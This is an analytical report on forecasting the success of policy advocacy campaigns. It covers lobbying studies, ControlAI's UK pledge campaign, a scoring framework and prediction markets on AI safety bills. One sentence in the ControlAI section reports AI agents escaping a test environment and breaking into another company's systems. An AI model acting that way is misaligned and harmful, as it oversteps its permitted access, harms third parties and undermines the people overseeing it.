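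Everyone on a side gets the same result, so comparing whole sides is fairer. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. Baumgartner and colleagues found that sides with more major players did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Including a group from *Fortune* magazine's list of Washington's 25 most powerful lobbying groups made no clear difference either.

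A campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills failed even though it had the backing of nearly 100 groups, including phone companies and consumer organisations, and faced no organised opposition. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with only two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, so supporters tried to attach the repeal to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, which ended the repeal's chances.

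The mix of groups in a coalition may matter more than the number of groups. Business won 9 of the 11 issues on which it faced labour unions. When business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won 9 and lost 7. An AI safety campaign might therefore recruit beyond its usual allies, although a few different results would erase the pattern.

### Why the richer side doesn't win more often

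One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together. Leech and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.05 to 0.30, between a group's resources and those of its allies. When drug companies and AIDS activists lobbied together for money to buy medicines for uninsured patients, each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500. Both won, so one could not detect any advantage for the richer partner from the result.

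Another reason is that a well-funded push for change tends to bring out well-funded opponents. Corporations, trade groups and professional associations together spent 12 times as much on lobbying as citizen groups did, according to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. But that money was spread across competing sides, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance.

Policy changed on only 1 of the 7 issues where the defenders of existing policy were much richer. It changed on 5 of the 12 (42%) where the challengers were much richer, almost the same as the 41% for all 98 issues. Money therefore seems more useful for stopping change than for producing it.

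Challengers' money mattered a little more in the study's statistical model. Moving a side from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents raised its chance of winning at least a modest change within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years there was no clear effect.

A third explanation is that existing policy already reflects past lobbying. Animal Ask, which researches strategy for animal advocacy campaigns, lists this as one reason existing policy is so hard to change. If an industry won a tax break in 1985, a study that began in 1999 would not count that victory. The weak correlations therefore show that money is a poor predictor of who will win the next fight, not that it has little influence on policy overall.

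This may help explain why another major study, by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found that wealthy Americans and business groups have much more influence on policy than ordinary citizens. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the two studies. They address different questions, and both could be right if money has more effect on which proposals come up than on what happens to them afterwards.

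Money may also help indirectly. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (2013) describes a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists working on 77 issues, which found that money alone did not make an organisation more successful. But richer organisations were more likely to have certain traits and use certain tactics, some of which were associated with success. A forecaster would learn more by checking for those traits and tactics than by looking at a campaign's funding.

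### What went with winning in 274 education campaigns

*Goals, Strategies, Tactics, People and Money* (Magee, 2020) analyses 274 state campaigns by 50CAN, the education advocacy network that Magee founded and runs. The campaigns took place in 17 states, with results from 2011 to 2019. Before each campaign, the local team wrote down its goal and the result that would count as a victory. At the end of each year, 50CAN's national staff scored the campaign as a win, a loss or progress made.

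The campaigns won 134 times (49%), and a win took 1.6 years on average. The likelihood ratios in the table below are calculated from the published win rates, with every outcome except a win counted as a failure.

| Feature of the campaign | Win rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small goal, such as free exams for low-income students | 56% | 1.3 |
| Large goal, such as rewriting the school funding system | 22% | 0.3 |
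| Used grassroots organising | 62% | 1.7 |
| Used coalition building | 56% | 1.3 |
| Used lobbying | 52% | 1.1 |
| Used policy analysis | 36% | 0.6 |
| Local director with a political background | 57% | 1.4 |
| Local director with an education background | 41% | 0.7 |
| Budget over $750,000 a year | 56% | 1.3 |
| Budget under $350,000 a year | 33% | 0.5 |

The size of the goal was the most informative feature here. Grassroots organising was the most informative tactic, but its ratio was only 1.7, compared with 21 for a bill in Congress that gets a vote. The result for coalition building is even weaker. About 107 campaigns used it, and a gap of this size could be due to luck.

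The state where a campaign ran seems to have mattered more than any tactic. The Florida and Virginia teams won nothing, while those in New Jersey, South Carolina and Tennessee won at least 70% of the time. Fewer than 15% of New Jersey's bills reach the floor, so a campaign there can evidently do far better than the average bill, perhaps by choosing achievable goals or winning changes that don't need a new law.

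Unlike most evaluations of advocacy, this one includes failures and measures success against goals set in advance. But 50CAN was studying itself, and its staff decided what counted as a win. Animal Ask cites research showing that lobbyists' estimates of their own success are higher than estimates based on objective data, so the 49% could be inflated. This would distort the comparisons between tactics only if staff scored some kinds of campaign more generously than others, which is possible if headquarters had favourites.

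The effects of the tactics are also hard to separate from those of other changes. Between the first three years and the last three, the share of campaigns using grassroots organising rose from 19% to 51%, the share led by people with political backgrounds rose from 21% to 81%, and the number of wins per year more than doubled. If the network was winning more because it had gained experience, anything it adopted late would look effective.

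Similarly, directors with Republican ties won 60% of the time, compared with 45% for those with Democratic ties, but 50CAN had placed the Republicans mainly in states where their party held power. A campaign that hires a Republican director in California can't expect the same benefit.

Campaigns with large budgets won more often, but each win cost about $390,000, compared with $219,000 for campaigns with small budgets. 50CAN moved towards smaller budgets, which makes sense if all wins are worth about the same, but not if the cheap wins were mostly free exams and the expensive ones were funding reforms.

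### ControlAI's signatures

A lawmaker's pledge looks like a more promising marker than a budget, because it comes from someone who can vote. ControlAI's UK campaign is the most prominent attempt to collect pledges on AI safety. It began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts and about three staff working on UK lawmakers. By 5 May 2026, it had 125 signatures. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put the number at "more than 125".

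The fullest account of the campaign is an assessment co-written by lgonza (2026), a member of Torchbearer Community. The authors disclose a conflict of interest, since Torchbearer collaborates with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft.

According to the assessment, about 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI, online or in person, and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. That is a high rate for cold outreach, but it would likely fall if ControlAI met every politician, because those who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

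Signing a declaration is the lowest level on Itad's four-level scale for champions, so what the signatories did next matters more. Two debates in the House of Lords followed. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed, then secured the first Commons chamber debate on regulating advanced AI, scheduled for 19 November 2026, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). None of these debates could change the law, but they took more effort than signing a declaration.

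### The shutdown amendment and the ban bill

The campaign came closest to legislation with NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input and tabled it on 18 March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

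The amendment would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres could have challenged a shutdown order in the High Court. Eleven MPs from three parties backed the amendment.

The bill evidently left the Commons without this power, because peers tried to add it again in September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) reports that the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones tabled a new version in the Lords. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop others from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

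In October, however, the government tabled its own amendment, which is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill was still not law on 1 December.

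If the bill passes with these powers, ControlAI could reasonably call it progress, though not what it asked for. It would be hard to tell how much credit ControlAI deserves. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic then found similar incidents of its own. A government might have wanted inspection powers after that even without MPs' signatures.

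The government has also opposed Sobel's other proposal, the bill to ban superintelligence. He introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

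Former ministers bring experience and attention, but they are easier to recruit than current ones, who have to support the government's position. Support from one serving cabinet minister would probably have been a stronger sign of adoption than support from all 15 former ministers.

The government has not introduced the AI bill that would deliver its promise of binding regulation, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, does not mention one. In it, Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also said the UK would put AI at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 next year.

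### Other British campaigns

The Torchbearer assessment compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Two of them collected pledges from local councillors or voters. The other six sought support from parliamentarians:

| Campaign | Support | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 1 year | Referendum on EU membership in 2016 |
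| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | Its Climate and Nature Bill has not become law |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | No single law sought |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 parliamentarians | About 3 years | Open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | No single law sought |
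| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers, 32 members of devolved legislatures | 16 months | No binding law by December 2026 |

The assessment concludes that ControlAI recruited supporters at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. Its ranking on speed depends on whether peers are counted as well as MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, so it recruited roughly three MPs a month. Zero Hour also recruited about three a month, the People's Pledge about seven, and the Big Ask nearly ten, even if its signatures are spread over the full three and a half years.

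A fair comparison also depends on what each campaign asked for. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to very little. When the People's Pledge started, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI asked politicians to sign a warning about human extinction, a subject many of them had never considered.

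However, a campaign can recruit MPs quickly without succeeding. The People's Pledge got its referendum with the support of 87 MPs, while Zero Hour has more than twice as many and still has no law. The Big Ask had signatures from 64% of MPs, but it also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The signatures may have helped persuade ministers, or they may have been another result of the same public pressure.

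Another problem is the choice of campaigns, all eight of which the assessment describes as well known and relatively successful. Without campaigns that collected 100 signatures and then failed, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for signatures.

Early day motions would allow a better test because their signatures are public. A researcher could take every motion in one Parliament that called for a new law, count how many MPs had signed each one after six months, and check which of the laws existed five years later. The researcher should also record which motions the government already supported, since those might attract more signatures and be more likely to lead to a law.

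A large number of pledges can disappear quickly. The Conservative Environment Network shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives lost heavily in the 2024 election. ControlAI's support is spread across parties, which should protect it from this kind of collapse.

Most of ControlAI's supporters also don't make the government's decisions. The Torchbearer assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These counts exclude ControlAI's 160 or more meetings with parliamentarians, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. But the executive's position was the strongest predictor in the 98-issue study, and a British government usually has even more control over legislation than an American president.

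### The case for collecting signatures anyway

Waiting for a minister may not be realistic on a new issue. According to the Torchbearer assessment, US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI started. With hardly any potential champions available, advocates had to win over new ones.

Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder and chief executive, argues that lawmakers must understand the danger before they will accept the downsides of preventing it. The campaign therefore aims to raise awareness first, then build a coalition, and then secure national laws and international agreements. On this view, a lawmaker's signature is valuable mainly because it identifies someone who can later sponsor an amendment or request a debate.

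Some evidence supports this. Sobel, Lake and at least two of NC12's co-sponsors were ControlAI supporters. An AI shutdown amendment probably would not have had backers from three parties if nobody had first found out which MPs were interested. The two Lords debates also gave peers a chance to learn who agreed with them.

But most signatories have not taken a step like this. Even if all 11 of NC12's backers had signed the statement, they would be about a quarter of the roughly 46 MPs on the list. Some backers might have acted without ControlAI, and the escaped AI agents gave everyone a new reason to pay attention from July onwards. The evidence is consistent with signatures making later steps easier, but it can't show that the signatures were necessary.

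ControlAI's work in other countries could provide a better test. By May 2026, one staff member in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence had followed. If hearings keep following similar briefings in countries with different governments and news, coincidence is a less likely explanation. Comparing these countries with similar ones where nobody held briefings would make the test stronger.

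The campaign should also decide in advance what would count as success. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is helping to lead it, told Ahmed that her idea of success includes investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". A government could make that investment and recognise the threat without adopting any of the binding rules that the 125 signatories called for.

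Miotti wrote in March that 2026 would be the year to turn the campaign's momentum in the UK into "concrete policy change". By early December, the closest thing to such a change was the government's own amendment to a cyber security bill that Parliament had not yet passed.

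## Can the markers be combined into a forecast?

Campaigns are often strong on some markers and weak on others. ControlAI has more than 125 signatures and allies in several parties, but the British government opposes its bill. A funder deciding whether to support a campaign like this has to turn mixed evidence into a single estimate.

Ivan Barkhorn, Nathan Huttner and Jason Blau proposed a way to combine the markers into a forecast in the 2013 Stanford Social Innovation Review article that discussed the Wyoming Range campaign. They developed the method at Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy, with the Hewlett Foundation and other organisations.

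### Nine conditions and a formula

Barkhorn and colleagues reviewed about a dozen earlier models, including Kingdon's, and derived nine conditions for a successful campaign from them. Users score each condition from 1 (not at all present) to 5 (fully present). The scores below are for an imaginary state bill that would require AI developers to publish their safety plans.

| Condition | Meaning | Stage | Score |
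|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Functioning venue | The legislature, agency or court works well enough for advocacy to be effective | Agenda setting | 4 |
| 2. Open policy window | Outside events increase demand for the solution | Agenda setting | 5 |
| 3. Feasible solution | A workable policy exists, with evidence of its benefits | Agenda setting | 4 |
| 4. Dynamic master plan | The campaign has a practical and flexible strategy | Adoption | 3 |
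| 5. Strong campaign leaders | Leaders can assemble and direct the necessary resources | Adoption | 4 |
| 6. Influential support coalition | Allies can sway the decision-makers who matter | Adoption | 3 |
| 7. Mobilised public | Relevant parts of the public actively support the solution | Adoption | 4 |
| 8. Powerful inside champions | Decision-makers who can overcome the opposition support the solution | Adoption | 2 |
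| 9. Clear implementation path | The institution responsible is willing and able to carry out the policy | Implementation | 3 |

The average score for each stage is used to estimate the campaign's chance of getting through it. Multiplying the chances for all the stages still to come gives the overall forecast. Barkhorn and colleagues adapt the formula to each campaign, and their article does not say how to convert a score into a probability. A simple assumption is to subtract 1 and divide by 4, so that a score of 1 becomes 0% and a score of 5 becomes 100%. For the imaginary bill, this gives:

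- Agenda setting: 4, 5 and 4 average 4.33, which becomes 0.83.
- Adoption: 3, 4, 3, 4 and 2 average 3.2, which becomes 0.55.
- Implementation: 3 becomes 0.5.

The product is a 23% chance that the bill becomes law and the state then carries it out properly. The first two stages alone give a 46% chance of adoption.

The formula does not include a base rate. The same nine scores would give a bill in Congress a 46% chance of adoption, although only about 4% of bills there become law. The venue score can reflect some of the difference, but cutting it from 4 to 1 would still leave the bill with a 32% chance. It would be safer to start with the base rate and use the scores to judge whether a campaign is better or worse placed than most.

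### How an average can hide a veto

Suppose the imaginary bill loses its one influential supporter, and nobody left on its side in government can overcome the opposition. The champion score falls from 2 to 1, but the average for the adoption stage falls only from 3.2 to 3.0. The chance of passing that stage therefore drops from 0.55 to 0.50, and the overall forecast from 23% to 21%.

An average of the markers falls far too little when the governor opposes the bill and the legislature lacks the votes to override a veto. Averaging lets a good plan, capable leaders and public support make up for a missing champion, but the governor can still stop the bill however high the other scores are.

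Barkhorn and colleagues multiply the stages because strength in one area "can't always counteract weakness in another". The same reasoning applies within the adoption stage. This is how other ways of combining its five scores would change the estimate:

| Rule for the adoption stage | Champion score of 2 | Champion score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the five scores | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Use only the lowest score | 0.25 | 0 |
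| Multiply all five probabilities | 0.04 | 0 |
| Take the fifth root of that product (the geometric mean) | 0.51 | 0 |

Multiplying all five scores gives too low a forecast, since a campaign that scored 4 on every condition would have only a 24% chance of getting through the adoption stage. Using the lowest score ignores the other four. The geometric mean is close to the ordinary average for a campaign without serious weaknesses, but falls to zero if any condition is completely absent.

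A forecast of zero is too pessimistic for a campaign that still has time to find a champion, as the Wyoming Range campaign did after Senator Thomas died. It might be better to estimate each veto player's decision separately. If the governor has a 20% chance of signing the bill and an override is out of reach, the forecast for adoption can't be higher than 20%, whatever the other scores are.

The choice of rule also affects how a campaign spends its money. With averaging, an extra point on any of the five adoption conditions adds 0.05 to the chance of getting through that stage, so improving the plan by a point helps as much as finding a champion who scores a point higher, and is usually much easier. If only the lowest score counts, improving the plan adds nothing unless the plan has the lowest score.

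Dalberg, another consultancy, uses a framework closer to the lowest-score rule. It covers an organisation's strategic position, its choice of tactics and how well it carries them out. According to Feedback Labs, an organisation weak in any one of these will probably run into obstacles.

Forecasters could instead multiply likelihood ratios, but this counts some evidence twice if the markers overlap. In the 98-issue study, policy changed significantly on 8 of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for change, or odds of 2 to 1. High visibility had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so including it would raise the odds to 3.6 to 1, or 78%. But the administration's support may have helped make those issues visible. Statistical models such as Nay's can allow for some of this overlap, but they need data on thousands of bills.

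### How campaigns and funders have used the framework

The simplest use of the nine conditions is as a checklist of what a campaign lacks. The most elaborate is to score the campaign twice, with and without a proposed grant, and take the difference between the two forecasts as the grant's estimated contribution. Multiplying that difference by the value of the policy and dividing by the cost of the grant gives a return on investment. If a law would be worth $100 million and a $1 million grant raised its chances by 10 percentage points, the return would be $10 per dollar spent.

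The Western Energy Project used the framework in its campaign to limit oil shale leasing and protect 2.5 million acres of public land. It estimated that its involvement raised the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. The Hewlett Foundation used the same method to compare clean electricity campaigns in ten states and one region. Its top choice was an increase in one state's renewable energy requirement, and it estimated that its grants would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points, to 90%.

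These estimates depend on how much the users expected their own work to improve the scores. A campaign that wants a grant has a reason to be optimistic, and a foundation may also want to believe that its money matters.

The framework was more convincing as a way to find problems, such as the Western Energy Project's choice of champions who lacked the authority to deliver the policy. The project's director, Laurel Angell, said lower scores prompted the team to ask what could be going better. A checklist without the formula would probably have been enough for this.

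Barkhorn and colleagues advise users to compare their forecasts with what eventually happens, but they report no such comparison themselves, and none appears to have been published since. The oil shale campaign was still under way when they described it. A proper check would take campaigns that were scored at the start, including ones that later failed, and see whether about half of those given a 50% chance succeeded.

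Arabella Advisors, a consultancy for philanthropists, later adapted the framework into seven elements:

- a consensus that there is a problem the government needs to solve
- a solution based on research
- advocates with the capacity to use windows of opportunity
- decision-makers who support the solution and can overcome the opposition
- active public support
- allies with enough political power to sway decision-makers
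- an institution able and committed to carry out the policy

Arabella tested and amended its version through research and interviews with advocates, policymakers and funders. As with the earlier lists of interim outcomes, this testing doesn't show whether the elements predict success.

### Should funders judge advocates instead?

The political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt had argued in 2011, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that politics is too irregular for this kind of assessment. They compared two US campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Both had run for many years with large budgets and broad alliances. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the cap-and-trade legislation never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

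Both campaigns would presumably have scored well on most of the nine conditions. The framework would have helped predict the outcomes only if it had given the climate campaign a much lower score for its champions or its policy window. Scoring either campaign now would not be a fair test because the outcomes are already known.

Teles and Schmitt also warn that an interim win can make the larger goal harder to reach. A modest law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust the activists who fought for it, and alert opponents. For example, a state that passed a weak AI transparency law might be less willing to consider mandatory audits the next year, even though the law would probably count as progress under the framework.

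In an interview with Firetail, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a new spin every day. Taken literally, this would mean an average wait of about 55 years. On this view, advocates need to be ready, but whether they succeed depends mostly on luck. Teles added that a bill's passage doesn't prove its supporters had a good strategy, since they may just have been lucky.

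Teles and Schmitt therefore recommend that funders spread their money over many organisations and judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. Funders should focus more on whether advocates can adapt, and whether others in the field trust them, than on the progress of a particular campaign. To do this, funders need staff who know the politics well enough to judge advocates.

Barkhorn and colleagues replied by citing research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only in regular environments, such as chess, where they get a lot of practice. If politics is as chaotic as Teles and Schmitt believe, experts' intuitions about it will be unreliable. An advocate who has just won with a publicity campaign, for instance, may overestimate the value of publicity in the next campaign. Kahneman also found that simple formulas giving every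 factor equal weight are "often very good predictors".

This is a good argument for using some structure, but a weaker one for this formula, which does not weight the conditions equally. For the imaginary bill, raising the implementation score by one point increases the overall forecast by half, while raising any one adoption score by one point increases it by only 9%. The scores also come from the kind of expert judgement that Kahneman's research calls into question.

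Judging advocates is also difficult. The 50CAN education network's win rate varied widely from state to state, so winning clearly depends on more than the quality of the organisation. A group of evaluators took a more moderate position in another response in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They agreed that nobody can predict exactly how change will happen, but said they help clients write down their assumptions to find out later which were wrong.

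A funder who supports a portfolio of campaigns still needs rough forecasts. Ten unrelated campaigns with a 20% chance each would have an 89% chance of producing at least one win. If a single election could make all ten fail, that chance would be lower, and the funder would need to know this before dividing the money.

### Forecasts for AI bills

Animal Ask reviewed the academic research on lobbying and recommended against using the published success rates to model future campaigns. It suggested that expert judgement or panels of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) were more promising.

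Several websites publish forecasts for AI bills. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 77 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies roughly a 77% chance. Polymarket uses real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open ask people for probabilities and combine the answers.

An early test was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to make sure their AI did not cause major harm. The state Assembly approved it 41–9 on 28 August 2024 (Ghaffary, 2024). While it awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, traders in the Manifold market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 17% chance that he would sign it, 6% that it would become law without his signature, and 77% that he would veto it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

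Counting milestones would have given a more optimistic forecast, because roughly 75% of state bills that get a floor vote become law. The traders could use other information, such as the seven Democratic votes against the bill and the many abstentions that one forecaster cited in the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. The forecaster saw abstaining as a polite way of voting no and put the chance of a veto at 60%, but admitted that their bets on Manifold were largely an "emotional hedge". Someone who wants a bill to pass may bet against it to soften the disappointment if it fails, so prices don't always reflect what traders believe.

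New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to write and follow safety protocols, shows how the odds can change as a bill advances. Both chambers passed it in June 2025. A Manifold question on whether New York would get an AI safety bill that year stood at 25% in late January and 63% in mid-September, according to the related questions listed on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* and a later copy of the page. The odds rose about fivefold, which is close to the likelihood ratio of about 6 for a floor vote in a typical state, although other news in that period will also have affected the forecast.

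The forecasts became less stable as the governor's decision approached. In early August, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* gave the act a 63% chance of becoming law. This rose to 70% in early December, then fell to 43% in mid-December. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December after negotiating changes, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

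Some of the fall probably came from uncertainty about what would count as the same bill. On 11 December, the person running the market said the market would resolve against the act if lawmakers replaced its text almost word for word with that of SB 53, California's new AI transparency law. After Hochul signed a heavily revised version, the same person used two AI models to compare it with the original, and both classified it as the same bill. A funder using these prices would need to know whether a forecast is about passing any law or the one the campaign asked for.

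A few people can also move the price in a small market. On Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025), a trader who had moved the price admitted that they had no news about the bill and didn't know the details. They had been adjusting inactive markets because the year was nearly over.

The Manifold market on whether California would pass an AI safety bill in 2025 hardly responded to SB 53. It stood at 51% in late January and 52% in mid-September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, according to the United States Studies Centre. Only 17 people traded on the question, so the price may have stayed the same because few of them were following the bill.

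In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Some traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* bet against the provision because of the Senate's Byrd rule, which restricts provisions in budget bills that are not really about the budget. Tene reports in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The traders were right about the result, but the lopsided vote suggests that political opposition mattered at least as much as the rule.

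We have too few of these forecasts to tell how accurate they are. A common measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The last available forecasts before the decisions on SB 1047 (23%), the RAISE Act (43%) and a California law in 2025 (52%) have an average score of 0.20. Using the early December forecast of 70% for the RAISE Act instead would improve the average to 0.12.

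Final forecasts can make a market look more accurate than it was. Polymarket kept its SB 1047 question open after the veto in case the legislature overrode it. The last trades listed by Struct implied a 99.9% chance that the bill would fail, but by then the odds reflected news of the veto rather than predicting it.

Federal forecasts have been unstable too. In May 2026, Polymarket gave Congress a 30% chance of enacting an AI safety bill before 2027, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. The market had only $1,900 in waiting orders, so a small trade could have changed the price. About two weeks later, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed the same market at 9%.

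Forecasters can also predict the milestones themselves. In June 2023, 33 people on Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) gave the Parliament a 62% chance of doing so by the middle of the month, and it did. A funder could also ask for two forecasts of a bill's adoption, one assuming a committee approves the bill by June and one assuming it doesn't. If the forecasts were 40% and 35%, the funder would learn very little from the committee vote, but if they were 40% and 5%, the vote would be a good time to decide whether to renew the grant.

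## Do milestones that work in one policy area work in another?

Most of the evidence on milestones comes from policy areas other than AI, such as trade, school funding and Medicare payments. Using it to forecast an AI bill's chances assumes that a milestone indicates the same likelihood of success in AI policy as in those areas.

### What transfer would require

A milestone transfers to a new policy area if researchers can measure it there in the same way and its likelihood ratio stays about the same. Suppose committee markups are six times as common among health bills that pass as among those that fail. The milestone transfers to AI if that ratio is also about six for AI bills. Even then, a markup will imply a different chance of passage if AI bills and health bills pass at different overall rates.

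It is difficult to test whether a milestone works in another policy area when that area has few successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that six of ten successful AI safety bills had reached a milestone, compared with 10% of the many that failed. Successful bills would be six times as likely to have reached it. But with only ten successes, the true share of successful bills that reach it could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 83%, which would put the ratio anywhere from 3 to 8. A researcher couldn't tell whether the milestone was as useful as in other areas or only half as useful.

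The closest research does not test whether milestones that predict success in one policy area also do so in another. It either applies one framework to many health issues or compares lobbying in different political systems, and reports which factors were associated with success.

### One framework, many health issues

In *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, Shiffman and Smith (2007) asked why political leaders pay attention to some global health problems and neglect others. They developed a framework of 11 factors in four categories and applied it to an initiative launched in 1987 to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. *Challenges to generating political prioritization for adolescent sexual and reproductive health*, a Kenyan case study, lists all 11 factors. The last column below suggests what each category might cover in AI safety.

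| Category | Factors | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Actor power | Cohesion among those working on the issue, leadership, guiding institutions, civil society mobilisation | Whether safety groups agree on what to ask for |
| Ideas | How advocates understand the issue themselves, how they present it to others | Whether they present AI as a threat to jobs, children or human survival |
| Political context | Policy windows, the structure of global governance | A change of government, an international summit |
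| Issue characteristics | Credible indicators, severity, effective interventions | Incident counts, evidence that audits prevent harm |

Campaigners can influence the first two categories more easily than the last. Maternal health advocates can cite the number of deaths and the treatments that prevent them. AI safety advocates can count incidents, but the catastrophe they most want to prevent has not happened, so nobody can measure how well audits prevent it.

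Researchers have since applied the framework to newborn survival, mental health, surgery and other issues. Of 155 studies on how health issues become political priorities in poorer countries, over two-thirds used either this framework or Kingdon's. The Kenyan study describes the framework's use across Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa as demonstrating its "transferability".

The wide use of these categories shows that researchers find them helpful, but not that strong leadership is equally good evidence of success in Kenya and California, which is the kind of transferability a forecaster needs. The categories are broad enough to describe almost any campaign, including one that failed despite good leadership and a cohesive community.

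The measurements also differ between studies. *Crises are a perpetual restart* compares maternal and newborn health in four settings affected by conflict or fragile government. It adapted the factors from the global level to the national and state levels, and left out how advocates presented the issue to others because there was too little data. These choices were sensible, but they make the results harder to compare with those for other issues.

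Another difficulty is that political priority differs from adoption. According to *Building a global policy agenda to prioritize preterm birth*, an issue has priority under the framework when leaders express sustained concern, their institutions enact policies, and they provide resources in proportion to the problem. Campaigners would usually call a leader's public concern a milestone, but under this definition it is part of the outcome, so it can't also be independent evidence that the outcome is coming.

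### Which factors recur in health

*Can frameworks inform knowledge about health policy processes?* (Walt and Gilson, 2014) applied the framework retrospectively to 22 papers, over half of them about reproductive health, maternal health or HIV. It found the framework very useful for comparing countries and policies, but suggested adding the level of conflict an issue causes. That addition would matter for AI, where a proposal, unlike one to improve midwifery, may threaten a large company's plans.

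*The emergence and effectiveness of global health networks* (Shiffman, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) compared the networks of people and organisations behind six issues: tobacco, alcohol, maternal mortality, neonatal mortality, tuberculosis and pneumonia. It concluded that networks matter, especially in shaping how people understand the problem and its solutions, but are only one of many influences.

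Newswise's *New international research reveals strengths and weaknesses of global health networks* reports that members of the more effective networks tended to agree on the problem and its solutions, give convincing reasons to act, and build coalitions beyond the health sector. Advocates at the United Nations for action on chronic diseases had capable leaders and a cohesive community, but little power outside the health sector.

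This is the best evidence from global health that a marker might be useful across issues. An AI safety campaign could reasonably treat support from unions or insurers as more informative than support from another AI safety group. But six networks are too few to separate the effect of a broad coalition from that of a worsening problem, a new treatment or a powerful donor. Shiffman acknowledged that all of these could explain why an issue gets attention.

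Global health research is weakest on adoption, the stage between an issue reaching the agenda and officials carrying out a policy. *The bit in the middle* (Berlan, Buse and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of this stage. It started with 146 articles on poorer countries and kept 28, of which 15 were single case studies and only 2 used statistical analysis. Campaigners, commissioners and clergy sometimes had decision-making power, so a campaign that tracked only legislators could miss some of the decision-makers. However, this literature doesn't contain a likelihood ratio that could be applied to AI bills.

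### Washington and Brussels

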